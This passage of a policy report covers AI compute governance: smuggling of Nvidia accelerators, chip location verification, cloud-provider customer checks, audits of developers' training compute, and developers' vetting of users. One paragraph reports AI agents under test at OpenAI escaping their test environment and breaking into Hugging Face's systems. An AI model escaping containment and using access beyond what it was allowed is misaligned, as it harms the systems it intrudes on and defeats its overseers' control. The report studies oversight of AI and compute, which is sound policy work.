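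The inspection failed in this case. In August 2025, according to EconoTimes, Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's storage site. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, the broker Willy Sun and others used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. Surveillance cameras recorded them, and prosecutors published the images when they announced the charges in March 2026. Sun pleaded guilty in late 2026. The founder, Wally Liaw, pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself.

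Counting boxes and reading labels could not expose a good replica, but switching on a random sample of the servers would have done so immediately. The inspectors could also have asked why a customer was leaving so many servers idle in a warehouse, when running them would have taken about 21 megawatts. If the charges are true, one of Supermicro's founders was also working against its compliance team.

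NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* describes the third case, the arrest of Greg Lui, owner of a California company called Earthmade Computer. He is accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China between 2023 and 2024 and giving US manufacturers false papers about their destination. The servers went first to Malaysia and Singapore. Exports to those countries required no license at the time, so the shipments appeared lawful when they left the United States. The new license requirement closes this gap, although a buyer who lies to a manufacturer can also lie in a license application.

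Law enforcement made the arrests in all three cases, though Nvidia says its own cooperation has led to prosecutions. Employees and warehouse workers may notice things that suppliers and officials can't see. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

### How many accelerators get through

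Court cases cover only the smugglers the authorities caught. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a wider investigation by the Financial Times, which found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China through Southeast Asian ports in three months of 2025.

Lui allegedly paid about $7.6 million for one order of 27 H100 servers, or roughly $35,000 per accelerator if each server held eight. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 28,000 accelerators. The true average price may have been higher, because newer chips cost more and buyers in China may pay smugglers a premium. If it was twice as high, the number falls to about 14,000. A reasonable estimate for those three months is 14,000 to 28,000 accelerators.

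The same method gives 7,000 to 14,500 accelerators for the $510 million worth of servers in the Supermicro case. Some of these may be the same chips as in the previous estimate, so the two estimates should not be added. Senator Mike Rounds's office, which supports the bill on informants, cites reports of at least eight networks with deals above $100 million each. That amounts to at least 11,000 to 23,000 accelerators over an unstated period.

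If smuggling had continued at the Financial Times' rate for a year, the total would be between 57,000 and 114,000 chips. A single quarter is a weak basis for an annual figure, because arrests and new rules change the flow, and nobody knows how much investigators missed. The evidence does support an estimate of tens of thousands a year. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at once.

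### Locating a chip after delivery

Location verification is meant to reveal when a chip has moved. In the version Grunewald describes, a trusted server called a landmark, whose location is known, sends a message to the chip. The chip replies with a cryptographic signature that proves its identity, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes.

The delay limits how far away the chip can be. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and it has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 kilometers. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 8 milliseconds from a chip that should be near Kuala Lumpur, some 300 kilometers away. The chip is no more than 800 kilometers from Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometers away, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds over fiber,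 or 13 over a radio link at the full speed of light.

The message should contain a fresh random number, so that nobody can record a signed reply in advance. A smuggler could put a computer in Malaysia to forward the message to a chip in China, but this would only make the reply slower. To fake the chip's location, the smuggler would need to extract its secret signing key and put the key in a computer near the landmark.

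A fast reply therefore rules out distant places. A slow reply is only weak evidence of distance, because the message may have taken an indirect route or been delayed by network traffic. The supplier can reduce this problem by repeating the test, keeping the fastest reply, and using several landmarks. The method is less useful near a border, where ordinary network delays can hide the difference between, for example, a data center in northern Vietnam and one in southern China. A disconnected chip sends no reply, which gives the supplier a reason to investigate but doesn't reveal where the chip is.

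Even a chip's exact location would not identify its user, because the chip sends the same signed reply whoever has rented it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out this limit in Nvidia's own product.

That product, Fleet Intelligence, runs a small program on the customer's servers. Nvidia describes it as a service that monitors the condition of chips and uses cryptography to check their integrity. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialize in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use the service and provide location information for government audits. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips.

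TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations. The product's cryptographic checks work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so they do not cover the H100s and H200s involved in most of the smuggling cases. The requirement would not have applied to Hao Global or Janford Realtor, because they were American companies and not neoclouds.

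US law did not yet require location verification in early December 2026, but Congress was close to passing a bill on it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor the inventory. These could be very different in practice, because an inventory check might be another count of boxes. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version a House committee approved 42 to 0 in March did not force companies to build in tracking technology and accepted some existing business practices as security measures.

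### The same check at the foundry

A foundry checking a chip designer needs to know what the chip can do as well as who ordered it, and the designer may have a reason to understate the chip's performance.

Before 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to treat a chip as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that AI chips use. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limit. A designer could also order a chip just below the threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product. The foundry could not always check the chip's performance itself, because its contract might forbid it to analyze the design file. Even with the file, it might struggle to calculate the performance.

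The rule of January 2025 therefore relies on facts that are harder to disguise. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can confirm the number of transistors with the packager. The rule presumes that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data center chips, and the foundry needs a license to send them anywhere in the world. It can overcome this presumption in three ways, which depend on a designer BIS has approved, a packager BIS has approved, or a designer that meets the rule's criteria for authorization.

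In November 2026, BIS narrowed the options for chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized. According to Morrison Foerster, the routes affected depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. A trusted packager's measurements are therefore no longer enough for some designers. The foundry still learns nothing about who will use the chips, because it checks only the designer, much as a server maker checks only its buyer.

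### The five questions at the supplier

For export controls, the check has to establish that no restricted-country company controls the chips. A supplier can establish only that the buyer and its parent were not restricted-country companies on the day of the sale, and that the order made sense for the buyer's business and site. That is nearly enough when a developer buys chips for its own cluster, at least until it sells or moves them, but not when the buyer rents the cluster out.

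The supplier directly observes only its own sale. It can later learn where the chips are through inspections or location verification, but to learn who is using them, it has to ask the buyer.

Buyers in the three cases faked end-use statements, shipping papers and serial-number stickers fairly easily. A building's power supply, the source of a payment and a chip's digitally signed reply are harder to fake, so a supplier gains more from checking these than from collecting another signed statement.

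The supplier has the most power to refuse a buyer before delivery, because few companies make leading accelerators. But Hsu needed only one reseller in North Carolina to accept him as a customer, not Nvidia itself. After delivery, the supplier can do little more than withhold support and repairs, as Nvidia says it does for restricted products.

A partial check is still worth doing. It costs very little, next to a $280,000 server, to look up a company's history and ask about its power supply, and doing so would have raised serious doubts about Hao Global. Smugglers also have to pay for replicas and relabeling to get around such checks. However, some honest new companies will face delays or refusals. The supplier's records can also help officials find large training runs on clusters that developers own.

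The supplier should therefore do the main check on a developer that buys accelerators for its own use. When the buyer plans to rent them out, the supplier can screen out some of the obvious front companies, but the cloud provider signs the contract with the renter.

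## Checking renters at the cloud provider

The Malaysian data center operator from the earlier example now has its 100 servers and rents all 800 H100s to the Singapore subsidiary. Unlike the server maker, the operator deals with the subsidiary every day. It tracks the hours the subsidiary uses, bills for them and can cut off access. Egan and Heim would have companies in this position check their customers.

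### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim's scheme would cover companies that rent out enough accelerators to train a leading model. In 2023 there were only a few of these, mostly US companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia. Egan and Heim allowed for adding chip sellers and companies that use their own accelerators, though they thought the government would probably need new legal powers to do so.

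Most customers of these companies would never notice the scheme, because full checks would apply only to those whose total use approached a threshold in FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested starting with the amount needed to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4's training had cost an estimated $50 million, so few customers would come close, and those that did could afford to comply. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute, or raise it if society got better at managing the risks.

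A provider often can't know in advance how much compute a customer will use. Egan and Heim propose keeping a running total of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. They expect providers to learn about most large customers much earlier, because renting thousands of scarce accelerators usually involves negotiating with a sales team.

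Besides the basic company details, the customer would supply its tax number, articles of association and the names of its senior managers. For key personnel and beneficial owners, the provider would also need any aliases, the date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identity number. Where relevant, the provider would also look into anyone the customer sublet the compute to.

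After that, the provider would watch for changes, such as a customer ordering much more compute than its stated project needs, or saying it is serving a finished model while its usage looks like training. The provider would record refusals as well as approvals, so that investigators could later see who had tried to obtain compute.

The cloud provider would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched an official high-risk profile. Egan and Heim suggest that the profile include being on a sanctions or export-control list and moving large amounts of data to or from a country of concern. Some of their other suggestions would also catch honest companies. One is having a director who currently holds a post at a research institution in such a country, but that director could be a respectable professor.

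The government could order a provider to suspend or end service to a customer that broke the rules. It could also fine providers for deliberate violations. Egan and Heim considered this power important because of the early history of the Bank Secrecy Act. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and might carry out its own spot checks. Companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organizations under special export restrictions, would need a license to rent compute above the threshold. Egan and Heim opposed a ban on all Chinese customers because they expected it to take business from US providers and encourage China to develop alternatives.

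The scheme is better suited to finding large training runs than to enforcing the current export controls. At 40 percent of full speed, the Singapore subsidiary's 800 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment that Heim and Egan sent to BIS in December 2023, supports a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which those chips would take ten years to reach. The operator might therefore never have to do the full check. Egan and Heim also suggested a lighter identity check for all customers, but it would have to cover each customer's ultimate parent to keep out companies from restricted countries.

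### Four roles for a provider

A longer study by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), *Governing Through the Cloud*, describes four roles that a provider can play in AI regulation.

As a securer, the provider protects the models in its data center from theft by guarding the building, installing security updates and keeping customers' systems apart. A thief who copied a model's parameters could run it without any of the developer's checks on users. Heim and colleagues think current measures can stop most opportunistic attackers if the customer also takes precautions, but almost certainly can't stop a government-backed hacking group.

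As a record keeper, the cloud provider stores information that investigators could use later, for example to trace who developed an AI system that malfunctioned and caused financial losses. This takes little extra work, since providers already keep most of these records for billing and maintenance.

A verifier compares a customer's statements with the provider's measurements. For example, a developer might say it used its compute to train several models, each too small to require reporting. The provider would check whether the pattern of use fits that account or looks more like one large training run.

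A cloud provider could enforce rules by refusing to provide the compute for a large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government, or by slowing down a suspicious job during an investigation. Providers can already close an account, but they cannot yet identify one forbidden model among a customer's programs without looking at the customer's code or data.

A KYC check uses the last three roles. Heim and colleagues recommend keeping verification separate from enforcement. An intelligence agency may discover that a customer is a front company even though its usage looks normal, and the provider should then be able to act on a government order without finding a problem itself. Separation also helps with a conflict of interest, because a provider that decides on its own whether to cut off a customer would lose income by doing so.

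### What the provider can measure

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial cloud providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers often already collect technical data on how customers use their machines, in order to improve their services. The table combines the measurements discussed in the interview study and in Heim and Egan.

| Measurement | What it suggests | How a customer could disguise it |
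|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators and the network between them | The largest job the customer could run | Hardly at all, except by dividing the order |
| Hours of use | An upper limit on total FLOP | Hardly at all, except by dividing the order |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and how steadily | By using the chips less efficiently |
| Traffic between servers | Which servers are working on the same job | By changing how the program communicates, possibly at great expense |
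| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Whether outside users are receiving answers | By adding false traffic |
| Activity of the chip's cores and memory | Whether the load is constant, as in most training | By varying the load, with some loss of speed |
| Precision of the arithmetic | Whether the job is AI or ordinary scientific computing | By using unusual number formats |

The first two rows are enough to set an upper limit on the size of a training run. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The Singapore subsidiary's 800 chips could do at most about a third of the training for the 70-billion-parameter model in 30 days. They could not finish it in that time even with 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast on an H100.

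A more precise estimate would use the chips' performance counters, which record how many instructions the chips have carried out. But this total doesn't show what the computation was for.

### Telling training from inference

In a large training run, thousands of accelerators work on one job. Each processes its own share of the data, then exchanges results with the others so they can all update the model's parameters. Traffic rises and falls in the same pattern across the cluster, while little data enters or leaves it. When a cluster serves a chatbot instead, small groups of accelerators answer separate requests, the answers go out to many internet addresses, and the load often drops at night.

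Heim and Egan thought these signs would let a provider recognize the largest training runs with high accuracy, mainly because of the runs' size. They estimated that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. A provider could hardly overlook a customer of that size. But Heim and Egan described their list as early research and gave no measured error rate.

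Heim and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained software on records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster. The software was 95 percent accurate at identifying which of ten model architectures, or designs, a job used, but this result doesn't show how often it would confuse training with inference. The researchers had also run most of the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware. A commercial provider has a much wider variety of customers, some of whom may be trying to mislead it.

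Even software that is 95 percent accurate could produce mostly false reports. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs that it must report, and its software misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the real runs and about 50 other jobs, so more than four in five of its reports would be mistaken. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers first ask customers to declare their purpose, then use software to test the declaration and have staff investigate uncertain cases.

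Telling training from inference has also become harder since these studies, because so much of training now involves inference. The network inside the cluster is therefore a weaker clue to what the renter is doing. Traffic to outside users may be a better one, since the attempts a model generates during training usually stay with the developer. However, a company that uses a finished model to sort its own archive also has few outside users, so a provider relying on this clue would sometimes mistake inference for training.

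### What a customer can hide

Ordinary encryption stops the provider from reading stored files and data in transit, but the provider still knows how much data moves, when, and between which machines. A program usually has to decrypt data before working on it, and the provider's systems may be able to read it then. Confidential computing, which the H100 supports, prevents this by processing the data inside a protected part of the chip that the provider cannot read. The provider can still count hours of use and measure power and network traffic.

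In a bare-metal rental, the machine runs none of the provider's software. The customer installs everything, so the provider cannot easily see what the cores and memory are doing. The provider still controls the network and the electricity supply.

These arrangements hide what a customer uses compute for much better than they hide how much it uses. A check based only on identity and quantity would work with all of them, but a provider trying to confirm the purpose would have less evidence. Honest customers have good reasons to want this privacy, because their code and training data may be their most valuable property.

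Confidential computing might eventually help the provider as well. The protected part of the chip can produce a signed statement about a program, for example that a developer ran a particular safety test and got a particular result. The provider would learn only this fact. Nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote.

A customer can also disguise its work, usually by making it less efficient. If a disguise reduced efficiency by a fifth, the $350 million training run would cost almost $90 million more. The extra cost would deter a company that only wants to avoid paperwork, but perhaps not a government with a secret military project.

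### Renting compared with selling

Heim and Egan compared chip exports with cloud rental to show why rental gives a government finer control. Chip sellers and cloud providers can both refuse customers from a particular country. Once the chips are sold, the seller has little control over them, but a cloud provider can keep checking who is using an account, measure how much work the chips do, and reduce or end the customer's access at any time.

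If the Malaysian operator discovers after 90 days that the Singapore subsidiary has a Chinese parent, it can close the account the same day. A server maker that discovered this about a buyer 90 days after delivery would probably have to report it and hope that officials could recover the servers.

But the operator can't undo the training done in those 90 days. At 40 percent of full speed, the subsidiary has performed about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 40 percent of what the 70-billion-parameter model requires. If it has saved a copy of the partly trained model, it can finish training elsewhere. A provider therefore shouldn't postpone the ownership check just because it can cut off a customer later.

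Heim and Egan also had US providers in mind. Their comparison is less favorable to checks at the cloud provider when the provider is abroad and has little to fear from US regulators. The November 2026 rule addresses this problem through the chip supplier.

### The US rule proposed in 2024

The US government has considered identity checks for cloud customers since January 2021, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 to stop foreign hackers from using US cloud services anonymously. The Commerce Department asked for public comments that September. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which also directed the department to require reports on foreign customers who trained large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) then used many of the public comments from 2021 in a proposed rule.

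The proposal, published on 29 January 2024, would have required US cloud providers to run a customer identification program and verify the identity of all their foreign customers, including the beneficial owners. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had the same duty. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), the rules had to take account of the type of account, how customers open it and what identifying information providers already have.

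The proposed BIS rule was much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme because it set no compute threshold for identifying customers. Its definition of a cloud provider, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, includes companies that rent out ordinary processing, storage or networks. Even a foreign shop renting a small server for its website would have had to identify itself, although the provider could adjust its checks to the risk.

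The reporting duty was narrower. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that it applied to transactions with foreign persons that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model that might be useful for malicious cyber activity. The news site FedScoop reported that the provider would have to give the customer's name, address, phone number and IP address.

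But the proposal did not settle which models counted, so providers could not tell exactly what they would have to report. The executive order had set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations and told the Commerce Department to update it, and the proposal left the technical conditions for later. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* notes that the department also asked which red flags should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training such a model.

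The department would also have gained the power to prohibit or restrict accounts for foreign customers or whole countries if it had reasonable grounds to believe that they were using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, a provider that knew, or should have known, that a reseller had not corrected its problems would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

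Heim and colleagues pointed out that these powers depended on a pattern of malicious cyber activity. The powers gave the government no explicit way to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later. The identification duty also did not cover US customers. The Singapore subsidiary would have had to identify itself to a US provider, but Hao Global, the Texas company in the smuggling case, could have rented the same accelerators without a check under this rule.

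Some critics objected to the breadth of the identity checks, arguing that identifying all foreign customers would do little against cyber threats, invade privacy and make US providers less competitive. For these objections, Heim and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. Their own proposal avoids much of this dispute by covering only the few customers with enough compute for leading models.

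CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, had almost the opposite concern. Its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* recommended going ahead only with the identification programs for now and developing them with providers to keep the burden down. Before requiring reports on training, BIS would have to work out how to decide whether a model had dangerous cyber capabilities. This would be very difficult for a cloud provider, which would have to report a run before anyone had tested the finished model. A FLOP threshold avoids this problem, but it measures the run's size rather than its danger.

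In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports. The revocation did not cancel his own 2021 order, so the identification programs still had a basis. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy, still listed the rule as proposed. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department has since finalized or withdrawn it, so a provider should check the current regulations before relying on its details.

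### Resellers, shells and split accounts

A provider can require its resellers to identify their customers, because it can cut off any that refuse. It may also notice from network traffic that 5,000 of a reseller's accelerators are working on a single job, and ask whose job it is. But it still has to rely on the reseller for the answer, and the reseller would lose a large customer by telling the truth.

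Shell companies are hard to identify for a similar reason, since the provider sees the name on the contract and gets the ownership papers from the customer. Heim and colleagues warn that criminals may also use AI to forge convincing documents. For large customers, they recommend the enhanced checks that banks use in high-risk cases, which can include an intelligence report on the owners. These checks are affordable when only a few customers rent thousands of accelerators, but much less so for every foreign account.

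A provider also has evidence that the chip seller lacks, such as the IP addresses, time zones and language settings of the people who log in. These may expose a careless front company. They would be less useful in the Singapore case, because Singapore and China share a time zone and many Singaporeans set their computers to Chinese. A customer can also hide its IP address. Payments from the parent company would probably be a better clue.

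Customers may also divide their work among several accounts or providers, as people once divided bank deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. A single provider can look for accounts that share owners, payment details or network connections. To find a customer that uses several providers, the providers would have to share information, which may raise problems under US antitrust law. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. The companies would still need a way to recognize the same customer under different names.

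### Developers without a landlord

Companies that own their accelerators don't appear in any cloud provider's records, however careful the provider is, because they aren't its customers. They may also be the developers that most interest a government, since building a data center makes most sense for a company with a large, steady need for compute.

Executive Order 14110 tried to fill this gap by requiring companies to report large clusters in the United States. It covered clusters with a fast network and a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Yet a cluster half that size could complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run in Heim and Egan's example in about two months. Heim and colleagues accept that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of training leading models. They also mention a chip registry that would require companies to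 report each sale or transfer of advanced chips. This would make the supplier's records the starting point for finding such clusters.

Some cloud companies develop models themselves or have invested in their largest customers. Heim and colleagues cite Google as a developer, and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic as examples of such investment. Such a provider has little reason to report a training run that it hopes to profit from. Its data may be excellent, since it knows exactly what it is running, but outsiders have to trust it to share that data.

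Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, whistleblower schemes and rules to keep the cloud and development businesses sufficiently independent. Inspections seem the most useful of these when a cloud provider trains its own models, because formally separating the two businesses would still leave them with the same owner. When the provider and developer are separate companies in a partnership, a regulator could compare the chip-hours each reports, though both might have the same reason to understate them.

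### Privacy and lost business

Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable for providers to routinely inspect customers' code and data. Even billing records can be sensitive. A competitor that learned how many accelerators a developer had rented, and for how long, could estimate the size of the developer's next model. The provider already has this information, so most of the risk comes from sharing it. If providers reported only suspected violations, fewer people would see it, but a government could not build a complete register of large training runs.

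Foreign customers may worry more about the US government than about their competitors. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 US officials used foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give them access to at least 42,000 accounts. As a partial solution, they suggest that providers report customers in allied countries to those countries' governments, which could then share some of the information. This would do little for a customer whose own government is trying to evade the controls.

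Customers who dislike the checks may move to providers in countries without them. Egan and Heim say US companies might also transfer their foreign data centers to owners outside the reach of US law. Some customers cannot easily move because they need a data center nearby or have to follow local data laws. Egan and Heim also expected that a high threshold would affect few customers, and that the United States could use its influence over chip supplies to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

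How much business would move to other providers is an open question, and Heim and colleagues call for research on it. This probably depends on the customer. A company that cannot pass the check has a strong reason to leave, but an honest developer that already fills in ownership forms for its bank has little reason to switch providers over one more form. The check is meant to turn away companies that cannot pass it, but it achieves little if another provider with equally good accelerators accepts them.

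### The five questions for a rental

Enforcing export controls requires knowing who can run programs on the rented chips during the contract. The cloud provider is well placed to find this out when it rents directly to the final user, but not when its customer is a reseller. For a register of training runs, the provider can work out the maximum possible size of a run, but often not whether the run took place.

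A cloud provider can see how many accelerators a renter uses and for how long, as well as the renter's traffic, logins and payments. It has to ask who owns the renter and what the compute is for. It can see almost nothing about the misuse of hosted models.

A customer can't easily falsify the cloud provider's usage meter, though it can split its use between accounts. It can forge ownership papers as easily as it could for a chip supplier, but the provider has more time to discover the forgery, and the customer has to keep up the deception for as long as it needs the chips.

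A cloud provider can refuse service at any point in the contract, which is the greatest advantage of checking there rather than at the chip supplier. But the provider may be unwilling to refuse, because a customer renting 800 H100s at $5 an hour each pays about $35 million a year, and a small operator might depend on that income. The penalty for ignoring a customer's Chinese parent company has to outweigh the income, and other providers have to face the same penalty.

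Checking the full ownership of every customer would be expensive and intrusive, but checking only those that rent hundreds of accelerators would add little to the rental price. The cloud provider should therefore do the main check on renters when the aim is to enforce export controls, with a threshold low enough to include the Singapore subsidiary. For a register of training runs, the provider's records are more useful for checking developers' own reports.

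## Checking at the model developer

A cloud provider has to check a model developer that rents its accelerators. When the developer sells access to the finished model, it has its own customers to check. Whether officials can believe the developer's reports about its training runs is a separate question from what the developer can learn about the people who use its models.

### What a developer must report about its training

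A developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, because it has to choose the number of parameters and tokens to work out how many chips it needs. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, for example, takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer's cloud provider sees this as about 12.5 million H100-hours of use, if the chips run at 40 percent of full speed. The developer also knows what the model is for and, later, how well it does in tests.

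This run is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after it learns that the model will meet the threshold. The developer in the example knows this at the planning stage. The duty applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the threshold does not count compute used for inference. A developer that makes a smaller model more capable by letting it work longer on each answer may therefore not have to notify the Commission.

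California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or have started training one. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about "critical safety incidents". Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Both states use training compute mainly to decide which companies the law covers, so officials get notice of a particular large training run only under the European law.

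California's incident-reporting requirement is also narrow. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that OpenAI did not have to report this, because the law defines critical incidents in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation.

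### Auditing the developer's figures

A developer may prefer to understate the size of a run, because notification brings extra duties under the AI Act and competitors would like to know how large the run was. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to be skeptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has worked in other industries. They want independent auditors to see confidential records, including how a company allocates its compute.

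Suppose the developer in the example reports a model with only 100 billion parameters, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens. Training it would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold. An auditor could first check the size of the model file. At 16 bits per parameter, it should be 200 gigabytes, so a 400-gigabyte file would show that the reported figure is false. The auditor could then check the developer's compute purchases. The developer paid for 12.5 million H100-hours, about twice what the reported run would need. The difference may be innocent, since developers also use chips for experiments, failed runs and serving customers, but the allocation records should show which jobs used the hours.

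The number of training tokens is harder to confirm. It doesn't affect the file's size, so the auditor has to rely on the developer's logs. The auditor would also miss any computing time that the developer left out of its records, such as time on a cluster rented by a sister company. Independent evidence of that time would most likely come from the companies that sold or rented out the chips.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which represents the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so an auditor today can catch a careless or clumsy false report but cannot promise that a developer has no hidden training run.

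The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach had much less access than they recommend. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. That investigation was about an incident rather than compute, but a developer that can set such terms could probably set them for a compute check too.

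Goyal and colleagues also tested how well an auditor can detect false evidence. They trained 1,500 small classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) and simulated a developer that sometimes passed off the response to one input as the response to another. Access to the classifiers' inner layers was decisive in catching the substitution. Small classifiers are very different from a leading AI model, and the experiment did not involve a hidden training run. Still, an auditor of compute faces the same problem if it receives only the developer's own summary.

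### Who may open an account

Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models, publishes many of its rules for checking customers.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that individuals must show a physical government photo ID and sometimes take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organization must also give its legal name, address and business registration number. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the documents. Anthropic requires the check only in a few cases, such as when a customer wants certain capabilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that signs of resale, or of use from an unsupported country such as China, can also trigger the check. Accounts that fail it lose access.

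The Singapore subsidiary from the earlier example could pass this check without lying. It has a registration number, an address and a manager with a passport. The list of required items doesn't include the company's owners, so Anthropic would learn of the Chinese parent only if it asked further questions or looked it up.

The parent matters because, since September 2025, Anthropic has barred organizations whose ownership puts them under control from places where it does not sell, wherever they operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). This includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in those places. The test for chips instead depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 60 percent of the customer. Multiplying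 the shares gives the Chinese company only 36 percent of the customer, yet it can control both companies. A compliance officer who only multiplied the shares would let the customer through, though Anthropic's broader wording about control should keep it out.

The Decoder reports that the ban also covers customers who reach the models through cloud services, and that Anthropic estimated the effect on its revenue at the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies soon found ways around the ban, according to unnamed sources in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, who described how Ant Financial gave employees corporate Claude accounts through an intranet connected to its Singapore company. The Free Press Journal reports that such workarounds apparently broke Anthropic's terms of service but not US or Chinese law. If that is right, a company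 that gets caught risks losing its account but not a government fine.

### Vetted access to stronger models

A developer may want to know much more about customers who seek capabilities useful to both defenders and attackers. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of its models with extra safeguards, lists Claude Mythos 5.2 as available only to approved partners and Claude Fable 5.2 as available to all customers. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* provide for programs in which customers apply for particular models or features, accept additional conditions and may lose access if Anthropic ends or changes the program. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which uses identity checks to decide who gets more help with security work.

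The case for vetting users is strongest where the request alone doesn't reveal its purpose. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with known biological weapons. In two cases from its September 2026 report, researchers in state-supported programs used Claude to study and redesign toxins, mostly with medical aims. The classifiers allowed nearly all of this work, as Anthropic intended, because similar work can lead to painkillers. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its strongest biology capabilities only to trusted users.

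But institutional credentials are not enough for that. Another researcher in the report was working on bird flu at an institution Anthropic considered credible, but connected from an unsupported region through servers in the United States and used an automatically generated email address. The classifiers blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher was using two of Anthropic's weakest. An identity check would still have been needed to establish where the researcher was and why that was a secret.

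### Watching use after the sale

Once a customer has access, the developer can examine each request as it arrives. Some misuse shows up only across many requests, so Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for its covered models for at least 30 days and has automated systems review them.

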